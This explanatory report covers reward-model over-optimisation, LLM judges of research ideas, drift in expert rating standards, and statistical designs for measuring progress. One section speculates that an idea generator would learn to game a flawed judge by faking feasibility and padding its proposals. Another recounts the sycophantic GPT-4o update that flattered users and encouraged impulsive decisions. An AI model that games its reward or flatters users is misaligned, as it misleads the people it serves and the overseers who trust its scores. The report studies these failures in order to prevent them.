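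The obvious remedy is to ask for new labels on the later answers. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a developer splits the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds and fits a new reward model for each. Every round covers a distance of d / k, and adding up the gains gives

R = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

The extra gain is β × d × log k, so going from one round to two helps more than going from three to four. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together.

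In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment with four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions per round, and each generator trained against a much smaller reward model. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence if training restarted from the original generator each time. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

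Pooling the labels from all four rounds gave the best results, but it also gave the reward model four times as much data, so that comparison alone can't show that fresh labels matter. A reward model fitted only to the latest 1,000 instructions also avoided the collapse, with no more data than in round one, so the freshness of the labels must itself have helped.

Restarting was important, because when training continued from the previous round's generator, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This seems to contradict the formula for *k* rounds, in which each round continues from the last, but the formula's gains depend on short rounds, and Wolf and colleagues trained far past the peak in every round. New labels seem to prevent over-optimisation better than they repair it.

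Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), updating both the reward model and the generator after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary training on 200,000. Not all of this tenfold reduction in labels comes from their freshness, because the method also picks the most informative pairs to label and adds a small bonus to every reward. Without the bonus, the generator's performance collapsed after a while even though new labels kept arriving.

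Ackermann and colleagues offer a cheaper option, which is to refit the reward model to the old labels but give more weight to answers the current generator would be likely to write. Each labelled pair gets the weight

w = (new probability of answer A × new probability of answer B) / (old probability of A × old probability of B)

They report that the method produces better chatbots and summaries than standard training, without new labels. It becomes less reliable as the generator's output drifts from the old answers, because a few of those answers then carry nearly all the weight. Developers seem to be abandoning fixed reward models. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general shift towards updating the reward model and the generator together.

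### What an idea generator could learn to exploit

Current LLM judges of research ideas make many errors. Chen and colleagues tested 14 LLMs against the expert votes in Ideation Arena. On overall quality, the best reached a soft accuracy of 72.56 per cent and most scored below 70 per cent, where guessing would give about 50 per cent.

Even the 72.56 per cent figure may overstate the judges' accuracy. Two experts who read the same pair agreed 56.8 per cent of the time. If a share *p* of experts favours the more popular proposal, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.568 when *p* is 0.68. A perfect judge of majority opinion would therefore match a single expert's vote at most 68 per cent of the time. The judges scored higher than that, so either the test used clearer-cut pairs or a different way of scoring, or the 56.8 per cent is too low. If the pairs were clearer-cut,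 the judges would do worse on ordinary ones.

A judge's errors do more harm when they form a pattern, because a generator can learn little from random ones. LLMs give much the same verdict each time they read a text, and Chen and colleagues found that LLM judges were consistently weak at assessing feasibility. The judges seem to have trouble recognising when a plausible-sounding proposal rests on a weak method.

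Nobody in these studies has trained an idea generator extensively against such a judge and had experts check the result, so we can only infer what it would learn. The most likely result is that it would learn to make its proposals look feasible. A proposal can name a real dataset, a sensible baseline and a number of GPU hours, and still describe an experiment that couldn't answer its research question. Adding these details is easier than fixing the experiment, and a judge that can't tell the difference rewards both equally.

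Training can also raise a system's score by making its writing clearer. In the first version of the Duke paper, clarity had almost as much weight in scientists' overall ratings as effectiveness did. An LLM can polish its wording far more easily than it can make an idea work, so training against a judge with those weights would probably improve the prose first. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a critique of LLM judges, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) write that these judges often confuse one criterion with another, such as fluency with relevance. If a judge confused clarity with feasibility in the same way, better wording would raise the scores for both.

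A judge that matched the experts perfectly would still pass on their weaknesses to a system trained against it. Ideation Arena's experts preferred the longer of two proposals slightly more often than not. If some of that preference was for length itself, a generator trained on their votes would learn to pad its proposals. Chehbouni and colleagues argue more generally that researchers validate judges by their agreement with human ratings without first establishing that the ratings are valid.

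The lack of a gain at Duke is weak evidence of over-optimisation, because picking even the single best of 50 ideas gives a KL divergence of only 2.9. The risk is much greater when a judge is used as a training reward, as Wang and colleagues suggest for their peer-review judge.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Something like this has already happened in ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

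In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the button clicks probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

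The checks before release didn't stop it. Automated evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. But a trial that measures whether users like the answers can't expose a model that has learned to produce answers users like. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

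Zhang and colleagues cite the episode as a case of tuning to static preference data, but OpenAI's accounts don't support that description very well. The clicks came from people using ChatGPT, and "fresher data" was one of the other changes in the update. OpenAI may have frozen the clicks before training began, but it doesn't attribute the problem to their age in either account or say that users' preferences had changed. The first account does mention time, but the concern there is that an answer can please someone today and serve them badly over the following weeks. Newer clicks of the same kind would have had the same bias, so the episode is better evidence for Goodhart's law than for drift.

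### Wrong from the start, or out of date?

A judge can fail because it was always wrong about some ideas, or because the experts have changed their minds since giving their ratings. For example, a judge might give high marks to an impossible experiment because the proposal names real datasets. If the experts would have rejected that proposal when they gave their ratings, the judge was wrong from the start. In another case, the experts might have admired proposals that apply a language model to a new field, but grown tired of them a year later. A judge that still rewards such proposals was right when the experts gave their ratings but is now out of date.

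Both failures look the same to a developer, who sees the judge's scores rise while experts grow less impressed. To tell them apart, she can ask the experts to rate some of the original ideas again. If their average rating matches the old one, the experts' standards have probably held steady, and the judge is misrating the new kinds of idea the generator has learned to write. If the experts' ratings of the original ideas have changed by more than noise would explain, the judge is at least partly out of date.

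The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping every label from every round, and Ackermann and colleagues reweight old labels without replacing any. Both approaches make sense when the old labels are still correct but cover the wrong set of answers. If experts have changed their minds, pooling preserves opinions they no longer hold, and a method that discounts old preferences would do better. The experiments by Gao, Wolf, Aouad and Asghari can't show how well relabelling works when experts change their minds, because all four used a fixed model in place of human raters.

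## How can progress be measured while expert standards change?

The most direct way is to have experts rate the old system's ideas again, mixed in with the new system's. The experts then apply the same standards to both sets, so nobody can mistake a general rise in leniency for progress.

### The score nobody can collect

Suppose scientists gave an old system's ideas an average of 5.0 out of 10 last year. This year they give a new system's ideas 5.6, and when they rate the old ideas again, they give them 5.4. (These numbers are invented.)

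| | Last year's standards | This year's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Old system's ideas | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| New system's ideas | unknown | 5.6 |

A developer who only compares 5.6 with 5.0 will report a gain of 0.6. The re-rating splits that figure in two:

naive gain = (5.6 − 5.4) + (5.4 − 5.0) = 0.2 + 0.4

By this year's standards the new ideas are 0.2 points better, and the other 0.4 is the shift in standards.

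Nobody can now collect the score that the scientists would have given the new ideas last year, because their standards have changed. If the change added 0.4 points to every idea, that score would have been 5.2, and the new system is ahead by 0.2 by both last year's and this year's standards. But suppose the scientists instead changed how they weighted their criteria, so that originality and feasibility each counted for half of a rating last year, and originality counts for 70 per cent this year.

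| | Originality | Feasibility | Rating last year | Rating this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system's ideas | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| New system's ideas | 6.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 |

The three scores a developer can observe are the same as before, but the missing one is now 4.8. The new system is better by this year's standards but worse by last year's, and a developer can't tell this from the overall ratings alone.

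A judge fitted to last year's ratings can estimate the missing score, as long as it played no part in choosing the new ideas. The recalibrated judge at Duke couldn't provide a fair estimate because the second-wave ideas had been selected for the high scores it gave them. Any fitted judge may also misjudge kinds of ideas that were absent from the old ratings. Similarly, *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score* (Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer, 2014) evaluated an automated essay scorer called e-rater as a way to keep exam scores stable. A program with fixed settings can't become more lenient, but its scores can still diverge from human scores if the essays change.

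### What each design can measure

| Design | What it measures | Main weakness | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-rate old and new ideas together | Gain by current standards, plus the shift if the raters are the same | Raters may remember old ideas | One rating per old idea |
| Repeat a few control ideas | The shift | Control ideas may not shift as the AI ideas do | A few ratings per person |
| Use fresh raters for both sets | Gain by current standards | The new panel may differ from the old one | Recruiting a second panel |
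| Compare ideas in pairs | Which system current raters prefer | Changed criteria can reverse the result | Keeping old ideas in the pool |
| Run several waves with an untuned comparison group | The effect of tuning and how long it lasts | People drop out | The most ratings |

Re-rating works best when raters don't know which ideas are old and see all the ideas in random order. The ideas should follow one template, as they did at Duke, or raters may recognize a newer model's prose. The old ideas should be a random sample, since the best-rated ones would score lower the second time through regression to the mean. An old idea can also become less original if another lab publishes it in the meantime, even though its text and the raters' standards haven't changed.

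Fresh raters can't remember the old ideas, so if they rate both the old and new sets, the difference fairly measures the gain by their standards. They are much less useful for measuring the shift in standards, because a new panel may happen to be more generous than the old one. First-time scores for the control idea at Duke had a standard deviation of about 2.46 points. The difference between the averages of two separate panels of 63 people would have a standard error of 2.46 × √(2/63), or 0.44 points, compared with 0.28 when the same 63 people rate twice.

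A developer can separate the effect of familiarity from the shift in standards by recruiting all the raters at the start and randomly choosing half of them to wait until the second wave. If these newcomers score a control idea differently than the first wave did, the difference is due to the shift and chance. Any further difference between newcomers and returning raters in the second wave comes from having taken part before.

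A pairwise comparison can still be misleading when the criteria change. In the second example above, scientists comparing the two systems' ideas side by side would prefer the new system's ideas this year but would have preferred the old system's last year.

To find out whether tuning helped, a study needs a group of ideas from the untuned system, which the Duke experiment lacked. Zhang and colleagues propose adding a third group from a "reverse-aligned" judge, which would pick ideas that scientists would be expected to dislike. If scientists rated these ideas as highly as the others, the judge's scores would have little to do with scientists' opinions, and it would be unsurprising if tuning brought no improvement.

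A simple version of this design needs only one survey after tuning. The two judges at Duke disagreed on about three of the six ideas they picked for each person. Imagine that 63 newcomers each rate three ideas that only the untuned judge picked and three that only the tuned judge picked. Each person's own leniency cancels out. The gain that such a study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is

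2.8 × s × √(2/3) / √63

where *s* is the standard deviation of one person's ratings across ideas. It should lie between 1.6, if all the variation is noise, and 2.46, if the raters don't differ in leniency at all. The detectable gain is then between 0.46 and 0.71 points, or a little more if colleagues from one lab rate the same ideas. The raw gain for unshared ideas at Duke was 0.57, so this survey would have had a reasonable chance of confirming a gain of that size. Repeating the survey some months later with another set of newcomers would show whether the tuned judge had kept its lead.

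### How exam organisations re-score old answers

Exam boards face this problem when they compare candidates from different years. For multiple-choice papers, they rely on common items, which are questions that appear in both years. If this year's candidates do about as well on the repeated questions as last year's did, the two groups are about equally able, and a rise in total scores means that the rest of the paper was easier. Common items are not enough for written answers, because markers can become stricter or more lenient.

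The remedy is trend scoring, in which this year's markers re-score a sample of last year's answers. Liao, Wang and Cao (2019) studied it at ETS, an American testing organisation, in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*. They used two versions of a licensing exam for new educators, with seven written answers worth 30 per cent of the total and 80 multiple-choice questions worth the rest. ETS had used each version at two sittings. The researchers took a random sample of more than 500 candidates from the first sitting of each version and mixed their written answers with those from the second. Two markers scored every answer.

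| Average total score | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| First sitting, original markers | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| First sitting, re-scored by the later markers | 84.3 | 82.0 |
| Second sitting | 83.8 | 82.9 |
| Apparent change between sittings | −1.4 | +1.7 |
| Change by the later markers' standards | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| Shift in marking (from unrounded scores) | −0.84 | +0.72 |

More lenient marking accounts for about two fifths of the apparent improvement on version B, while stricter marking accounts for more than half of the apparent decline on version A. Because marking shifted in opposite directions within one exam programme, a general rule about how markers change could not have corrected for both shifts.

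Liao and colleagues then adjusted the results by comparing the original and re-scored totals of the candidates in the sample. If 40 per cent of the re-scored totals fall below 80 and 40 per cent of the original totals fall below 79, an 80 from the later markers counts as a 79 on the original scale. Applying this conversion to the second sitting estimates the score missing from the two-by-two table.

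Subtracting one number from every score would have been less accurate. On version B, the later markers were most generous to weak candidates, by more than 1.5 points at the bottom of the scale. On version A, they were strictest in the middle. ETS usually considers half a point a large error for this exam, and if it had not re-scored the old answers, its conversions would have been off by an average of 0.91 points on version A and 0.75 on version B. At the pass marks Liao and colleagues examined, though, at most 3 per cent of candidates would have had a different result.

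Re-scoring can also take less work than the full procedure. With one marker per old answer instead of two, the error was only 0.27 to 0.41 points. One marker may also be enough for ideas, where an average over many old ideas matters more than a precise score for any one of them.

The conversion assumes that later markers treat new answers as they treat old answers of similar quality. This is reasonable when both groups of candidates answer the same questions. It is riskier for a new ideation system, which may produce ideas unlike any in the old sample. If it does, the conversion fails for the same reason as in the example with changed criteria.

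Trained markers' standards don't seem to drift far. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay markers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on students' scores was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide. The size of the drift may differ for scientists who rate research ideas, because they usually have none of the training, detailed rubrics and supervision that exam markers generally have.

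*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that the common practice of re-scoring equal numbers of old answers from each score level can make stable marking look like drift. Suppose 200 essays originally scored 1 and 800 scored 2. Standards haven't changed, but marking is noisy, so on a second marking 100 of the low scores would go up and 100 of the high scores would go down. These changes cancel out across all 1,000 essays, but a sample with equal numbers from each level would probably show a higher average on the second marking, because half of the low scores go up and only an eighth of the high scores go down.

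- A proportional sample of 40 low and 160 high essays has 20 rises and 20 falls, so the average stays the same.
- A balanced sample of 100 low and 100 high essays has 50 rises and about 12 falls, so the average goes up by 0.19 points.

A balanced sample contains too many essays that scored low by bad luck. In simulations, Donoghue and Sgammato found that the usual significance test gave far too many false alarms with balanced samples but worked well with proportional ones. If the original markers scored some answers twice, a better test for either kind of sample compares the new scores with those second scores separately at each original score level, then combines the results. Its false-alarm rate averaged about 2 per cent or less.

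A developer who re-rates ten excellent, ten average and ten poor ideas could make the same mistake. Choosing old ideas at random avoids it.

### How many raters and control ideas?

The Duke figures make it possible to plan a study that could detect a shift. The number of people needed is

people = (2.8 × standard deviation of individual changes / shift)²

Individual changes in score for the control idea had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Detecting a shift of 0.44 points therefore takes (2.8 × 2.2 / 0.44)² = 14², or about 200 people. Detecting half that shift would take four times as many. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for significance at the usual 5 per cent level, and 0.84, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift.

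Extra control ideas can replace extra people. If each person re-rates *m* ideas and the noise in each score is independent, the variance of that person's average change is 1/m of what it would be with one idea. The 63 people at Duke would then have needed about four control ideas each. Three each would have given a 77 per cent chance of detecting the shift, just short of the target.

The noise may not be independent, since someone in a good mood may score every idea higher that day. The next table shows the results if the changes in one person's scores for different ideas have a correlation of 0.2.

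| Control ideas per person | People needed, independent noise | People needed, correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 |
| 4 | 50 | 80 |
| 8 | 25 | 60 |

With correlated noise, at least 40 people would be needed, however many control ideas were used. The correlation seems to be small, based on the side study in which 24 people at Duke rated every idea twice. The width of that study's confidence interval implies that a person's average change had a standard deviation of about 0.89 points, close to the 0.85 or so that independent noise would give if each person re-rated seven ideas. With only 24 people, though, a correlation of 0.2 is still possible.

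Zhang and colleagues used one control idea because the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes, and they worried that a longer one would tire people and lower the response rate. At that pace, three more ideas would add roughly ten minutes. But they could have improved the study without lengthening it. When every score is equally noisy, the variance of the drift-corrected gain is proportional to

1 / AI ideas + 1 / control ideas

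The sum of the reciprocals of the two group sizes is 1.17 with six AI ideas and one control, but 0.58 with four AI ideas and three controls. Splitting the same seven ideas more evenly would have halved the variance and reduced the smallest gain the study could reliably detect from about 0.85 points to 0.6.

### More ideas or more raters per idea?

A developer who can afford 1,000 ratings could collect one rating for each of 1,000 ideas or ten for each of 100. Rating more ideas is usually better for comparing the average quality of two systems. Given the variances that Cortes and Lawrence estimated for conference reviews, the average score for 1,000 papers with a different reviewer for each has a standard error of 0.05 points. With 100 papers and ten reviewers each, the error is 0.12, because extra reviewers reduce the noise in each paper's score but can't make up for sampling fewer papers.

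Other uses need more raters. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, a project between Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, simulated thousands of ways of dividing a budget. They based the simulations on datasets in which many people had labelled the same items, such as social media comments that might be toxic. Each simulation compared two models, one that answered just as the human raters did and a slightly corrupted copy of it. They then checked whether a significance test could identify the better one.

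The best way to divide ratings between more items and more raters per item depended on how the test scored the models. In the summary *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty explain that more items help when the score is agreement with the majority vote, while more raters per item help when the score reflects the whole range of human opinion. Every dataset had at least one scoring method that needed no more than 1,000 ratings, nearly always with more than ten raters per item. The usual three to five raters per item were often too few.

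The datasets did not include research ideas, so the figure of ten is only a rough guide here, but the distinction still applies. Someone comparing two systems' average scores should spread the ratings over many ideas, while checking an automated judge on individual ideas, or finding out which ideas divide experts, requires several ratings per idea.

Both calculations can be too optimistic if a few people supply most of the ratings. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tracked which rater gave each label instead of treating all labels as independent. In the dataset of toxic comments, where the same raters had labelled batches of 20, preserving these batches raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. For some other scoring methods, the number only doubled.

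Given the conference variances, if 20 reviewers supply all 1,000 ratings, differences in their leniency raise the standard error of the average from 0.05 to 0.12 points. This extra error mostly disappears if the same 20 people rate both systems, which is another reason to rate old and new ideas together.

### What the Duke recommendations would fix

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers report stability metrics, repeat control ideas, use several waves and explicitly model drift. These practices are useful, but the list omits the untuned comparison group, which they mention only when discussing future work.

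An ICC or a kappa is easy to report once people have rated some ideas twice. It shows how far to trust a single rating, but not whether a system improved. The standard error of measurement is more practical because a developer can use it directly in a sample-size calculation.

Repeated controls would help most if there were several per person and some came from the old AI system. The old system's ideas are closer to what the developer wants to measure than human-written controls are, and re-rating them directly shows how much the new system has improved on the old one by current standards.

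The advice to use several waves is sound if each wave includes both the tuned and the untuned system. Without the untuned system for comparison, researchers could not tell whether a change in the tuned system's scores between waves came from its ideas or from the experts' standards.

Modelling drift is the least convincing of the four approaches when used alone. At Duke, neither survey conditions, such as the time of day, nor the rater's seniority significantly predicted the control idea's score. The only strong predictor was a summary of the rater's own scores on the eight dimensions, weighted by how important she had said each one was. She gave those scores in the same survey as the overall rating, so if she had become more generous about originality and clarity, adjusting for the summary would hide part of the shift the model was meant to detect. Modelling drift is more useful with many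 waves and repeated ideas, because the model can then estimate a trend instead of explaining a single difference.

### Do comparisons over time need a fixed set?

A fixed set of ratings lets developers compare results from different papers, which they can't do if each team uses its own raters at a different time. A benchmark that changes every year may seem to defeat this purpose. Fixed ratings also save experts the time of re-rating old ideas for each new system.

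A fixed set of ratings lets researchers compare old and new systems on images, but not on ideas. ImageNet has a label for every test photograph, so researchers can test new and old models on the same photographs. A new idea has no rating in the old set, so either people must rate it later or a judge must estimate what the earlier raters would have thought. Later ratings mix progress with changes in the raters' standards, and the estimates depend on how well the judge handles new kinds of idea.

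Developers can keep the set of old ideas fixed as expert standards change. Each team would have its raters score a random sample of these ideas alongside its own system's ideas and publish both averages. Two teams could then compare their systems by the margin over the old ideas, even if one panel was more generous. The comparison would still be imperfect if the panels weighted the criteria differently, but publishing scores for each criterion would help expose the difference. The original ratings would remain useful for quick checks during development and for measuring how much standards had shifted.

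The shared ideas should stay in use for as long as possible, because errors accumulate if each round re-rates only ideas from the round before. If 63 people each rate four repeated ideas, one round's estimate of the shift has a standard error of about 0.14 points. Linking nine such rounds raises it to 0.42, about as large as the shift at Duke. Re-rating some of the original ideas in every round avoids this, although those ideas will eventually become dated. Benchmark maintainers could therefore replace a few at a time and have raters score the outgoing and incoming ideas together before each change.

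## Why do expert standards change, and should an AI system follow them?

Experts change their standards when they learn something, but also for reasons unrelated to the ideas they are judging, such as tiredness or what they have just read. An AI system should follow the changes that come from learning and ignore the others. This is hard because different causes can have the same effect on ratings, and because a system rewarded for pleasing current judges can also raise its score by changing their standards.

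Zhang and colleagues didn't identify a cause in the Duke experiment, and it's unclear from their revised figures whether standards changed at all. The evidence on causes comes from other tasks, most of them simpler than judging a research idea.

### New knowledge

An original idea becomes familiar once somebody publishes it, so its originality score can fall while the standard stays the same. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) lists new information as one reason preferences shift, along with social influence and changes in who is answering.

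A system should follow this kind of change, and it may not need new ratings to do so. The judge at Duke looked up related papers before scoring an idea. If its developers repeated the search a year later, they should find the new publication, and the idea would score lower on originality even though the weight on originality hadn't changed. New ratings are needed when a search can't reveal what has changed. For example, if a popular laboratory technique turns out to be unreliable, experts may distrust every proposal that depends on it well before published papers reflect their doubts.

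New knowledge probably doesn't explain the Duke result. The surveys were about three weeks apart, and the control idea came from an already published paper. If the idea's score changed at all, it rose, whereas a loss of novelty would have lowered it.

### Learning by rating

People need criteria to grade AI outputs, but they work out some of those criteria by grading. A scientist who has never read an AI-written proposal is unlikely to decide in advance to penalise proposals that rely on datasets that don't exist. Once she has come across a few, she will check for them every time, and her earliest scores will no longer reflect how she would judge those ideas. This is called criteria drift. The evidence for it is qualitative, so it shows that people revise their criteria as they grade but not how much their scores change.

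*How Annotation Trains Annotators* measures a similar process. Its 25 annotators labelled AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence an adolescent. Ten of the annotators were psychologists or communication experts, and the other 15 were teachers, parents or adolescents. Everyone labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 more over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. For each dialogue, they chose from 20 influence techniques, such as flattery, and wrote down the possible consequences of giving in.

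On the second pass, annotators kept about 65 per cent of their original technique labels. The total number of labels hardly changed (1,821, then 1,816), but annotators used some broad categories less and more specific ones more. Use of "liking" fell by 25 per cent, and use of "labeling" rose by 46 per cent. The experts also listed more consequences, 3.27 per dialogue instead of 2.28, while the others stayed at about 2.5.

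To test whether the later labels were better, the researchers showed an LLM 30 dialogues with either the early or the late labels, then had it label the dialogues from the middle of the project. On a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the annotators' labels was 0.521 with the early examples and 0.536 with the late ones. This small gain may not reflect better judgement. After the first week, the annotators attended a session that cleared up questions about the task. The middle and late labels both came after this session, so the late examples could fit the middle labels better even if the session only taught the annotators shared conventions.

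Tiredness could also explain some of the changes. Annotators rated the workload about a fifth higher after the final week than after the first, and they were less satisfied with their performance, although they felt more competent. The researchers think this shows learners noticing their own mistakes, but tired people might give similar answers. To separate the effects of practice from those of fatigue and the session, the study would have needed a comparison group that labelled the 30 dialogues twice and skipped the ones in between.

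If a rater has learned to spot a real flaw, an AI system should follow her new standard. Developers can also let experts do much of this learning before their ratings count, by giving them a practice batch first or letting them revisit their early scores at the end.

### What else is in the pile

Levari and colleagues (2018) found that people widen a category as instances of it become rare. For example, when clearly unethical research proposals became rarer, people started to object to milder ones.

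*‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports one such experiment. Students read 240 statements, some clearly healthy, some clearly ill and some ambiguous, and decided whether each described part of a mental illness. For 71 students, each type made up a third of the statements throughout. For another 67, the share of clearly ill statements fell from a third in the first 96 to about 4 per cent in the last 72, or roughly three statements. If the category widens, the second group should eventually count more of the ambiguous statements as illness than the first group does. Both groups will have read the same number of statements by then, so practice and boredom can't explain the difference.

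An ideation system that improves could create the same situation for its judges. In an extreme case, a rater might always call the worst fifth of the ideas she reads "poor". If last year's ideas were spread evenly from 0 to 10 in quality, she called those below 2 poor. If this year's system filters out everything below 4, the ideas are spread evenly from 4 to 10, and she calls those below 5.2 poor. An idea of quality 5 has gone from acceptable to poor, and she still rejects 20 per cent of the ideas although their average quality has risen from 5 to 7.

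Here stricter standards hide progress, whereas more lenient ones would exaggerate it. A system shouldn't follow the change, because experts are reacting to the other ideas in the batch and haven't changed their view of what makes an idea good. Developers can limit this effect by keeping the mix of ideas steady, such as by including some of known low quality in every survey.

### Exposure to AI output

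Scientists who rate AI-generated ideas read a lot of AI output, and this may affect their judgement. Glickman and Sharot (2025) found that people who interacted with a biased AI system became more biased themselves. The AI had learned from slightly biased human judgements, and it exaggerated the bias. Their experiments involved perceptual, emotional and social judgements, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to judgements of research ideas.

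An ideation system that learns from its users' ratings could create a similar loop. Suppose it slightly overrates proposals that combine two fashionable methods. Scientists read dozens of these, come to see them as typical of good ideas, and score them highly. The next version learns from those scores and favours such proposals even more. The more closely the system follows its raters, the faster this would happen.

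Reading AI output can also change an expert's standards for the better. A scientist may learn about a useful technique from an AI proposal and rightly value it from then on. One way to tell this kind of learning from distortion is to ask whether her reasons would convince a colleague who hadn't read the system's output.

### Fatigue and working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that stress and distress during annotation may change what raters reward. They offer five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but haven't shown that this happens. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from people who label harmful content, with less from people who compare ordinary answers.

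The argument about averaging is still useful. Averaging doesn't remove a shift that most raters share, including one caused by a temporary state such as exhaustion. Suppose rested raters prefer idea A to idea B 60 per cent of the time and exhausted raters prefer it 40 per cent of the time. If two thirds of the ratings come from exhausted raters, A wins only 47 per cent of comparisons, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions would only make the wrong result look more certain.

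The scientists at Duke rated seven ideas in half an hour, which is far less work than weeks of paid annotation. Still, working conditions could slightly affect ratings in a survey that reaches a whole department during exam week. An AI system has no reason to follow a shift in ratings caused by poor working conditions, and the remedy is to improve those conditions.

### How a system can keep up

If an AI judge only ranks ideas, its developers can ignore a general rise in experts' leniency, but they need to track which qualities count and how much. They can do this by collecting new preferences regularly or giving old ones less weight.

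*ARF-RLHF* (Yuxuan Zhang, 2025) collects new preferences without asking anyone for a rating. A small model classifies a user's reply to each answer as positive, neutral or negative. A second model learns from these labels, mixed with older data to preserve what it learned earlier, and supplies the reward for training. In a test that simulated a change of preference every 500 steps, the method adapted to each one. The small model was 70 to 76 per cent accurate on standard sentiment datasets. But a pleased reply is much like a thumbs-up, so a system trained this way may also learn to flatter users.

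Son and colleagues give old preferences less weight. Their method, Non-Stationary DPO, adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a generator on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO computes a margin:

margin = τ × [log(new probability of preferred answer / original probability) − log(new probability of rejected answer / original probability)]

The margin is large if training has made the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The constant τ controls how closely the generator stays to its original behaviour. DPO then adjusts the generator to minimise the sum of −log σ(margin) over all pairs, where σ is the curve from the Bradley–Terry model. Non-Stationary DPO multiplies each pair's term by a weight:

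weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

*t* is the time step at which someone expressed the preference, *T* is the present time step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The weights below assume *T* = 101 and γ = 0.95, the value Son and colleagues used in several experiments.

| Time step of the preference | Weight |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.006 |

The weight halves about every 13.5 steps. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

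Non-Stationary DPO worked well when preferences changed sharply. In one experiment, Son and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 pairs of answers. One reward model labelled the pairs up to a certain step, and a different one labelled the rest. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, Non-Stationary DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate at predicting current preferences than ordinary methods, which had mostly learned the old ones. In another experiment, the labels shifted gradually from American answers in opinion surveys to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Non-Stationary DPO was right more than 60 per cent of the time, against about 55 per cent for the other methods.

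In all of these experiments, the researchers created the change by swapping one source of labels for another, so no person changed their mind. Swapping reward models can reverse almost every label, a far more drastic change than the Duke data suggest.

### The cost of following noise

Son and colleagues also tested discounting on preferences that didn't change, and it did no harm. They conclude that developers can use it even when they don't know whether preferences have shifted. This is reasonable for a dataset as large as theirs but risky for a few hundred expert ratings.

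Discounting throws away information. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted preferences that would be as informative as the discounted ones:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With γ = 0.95, 100 time steps of data count as about 39. Son and colleagues' 10,000 pairs therefore shrink to about 3,900, which is still plenty, and the reward model that labeled them always gives the same pair the same label. The 246 ratings of AI ideas at Duke would shrink to about 95, and random errors in the fitted weights would grow by a factor of 1.6.

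The theory behind the method makes the same point. It sets γ according to how much preferences change in total:

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

*B* is the total distance that the true preference weights move, and *d* is the number of weights. With eight criteria and 100 steps, a total movement of 2 gives γ = 0.95. A movement of 0.02 gives 0.995, which keeps nearly all the information in the old data. No movement gives 1, which means no discounting. But the theory assumes that the developer knows *B*. A developer who mistakes noise for change will overestimate *B* and discard good data. Allowing for change also weakens the guarantee. Halving the bound on the error takes 16 times as many preferences, compared with four times for standard methods that assume preferences stay the same.

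A simple calculation shows when old ratings are worth keeping. Suppose two equally large surveys each estimate a weight with standard error *s*, and the true weight shifts by δ between them. Using only the new survey gives an expected squared error of s². Averaging both surveys halves the noise but puts the estimate off by half the shift:

squared error when averaging = s² / 2 + δ² / 4

Averaging the old and new estimates of a weight is better as long as δ, the change in the weight, is less than √2 × s, where s is the standard error of each estimate. In the first version of the Duke paper, the weight on effectiveness had a standard error of 0.088. A judge fitted to both surveys, with half of the ratings behind it out of date, would therefore predict current opinion better than one fitted only to the new survey, unless the weight had changed by more than about 0.12, or a fifth of its value.

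### Ratings with no preference behind them

Sometimes there is no standard to follow. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some annotation responses express no stable preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered a question because an interviewer asked it, then gave unrelated answers to the same question months later.

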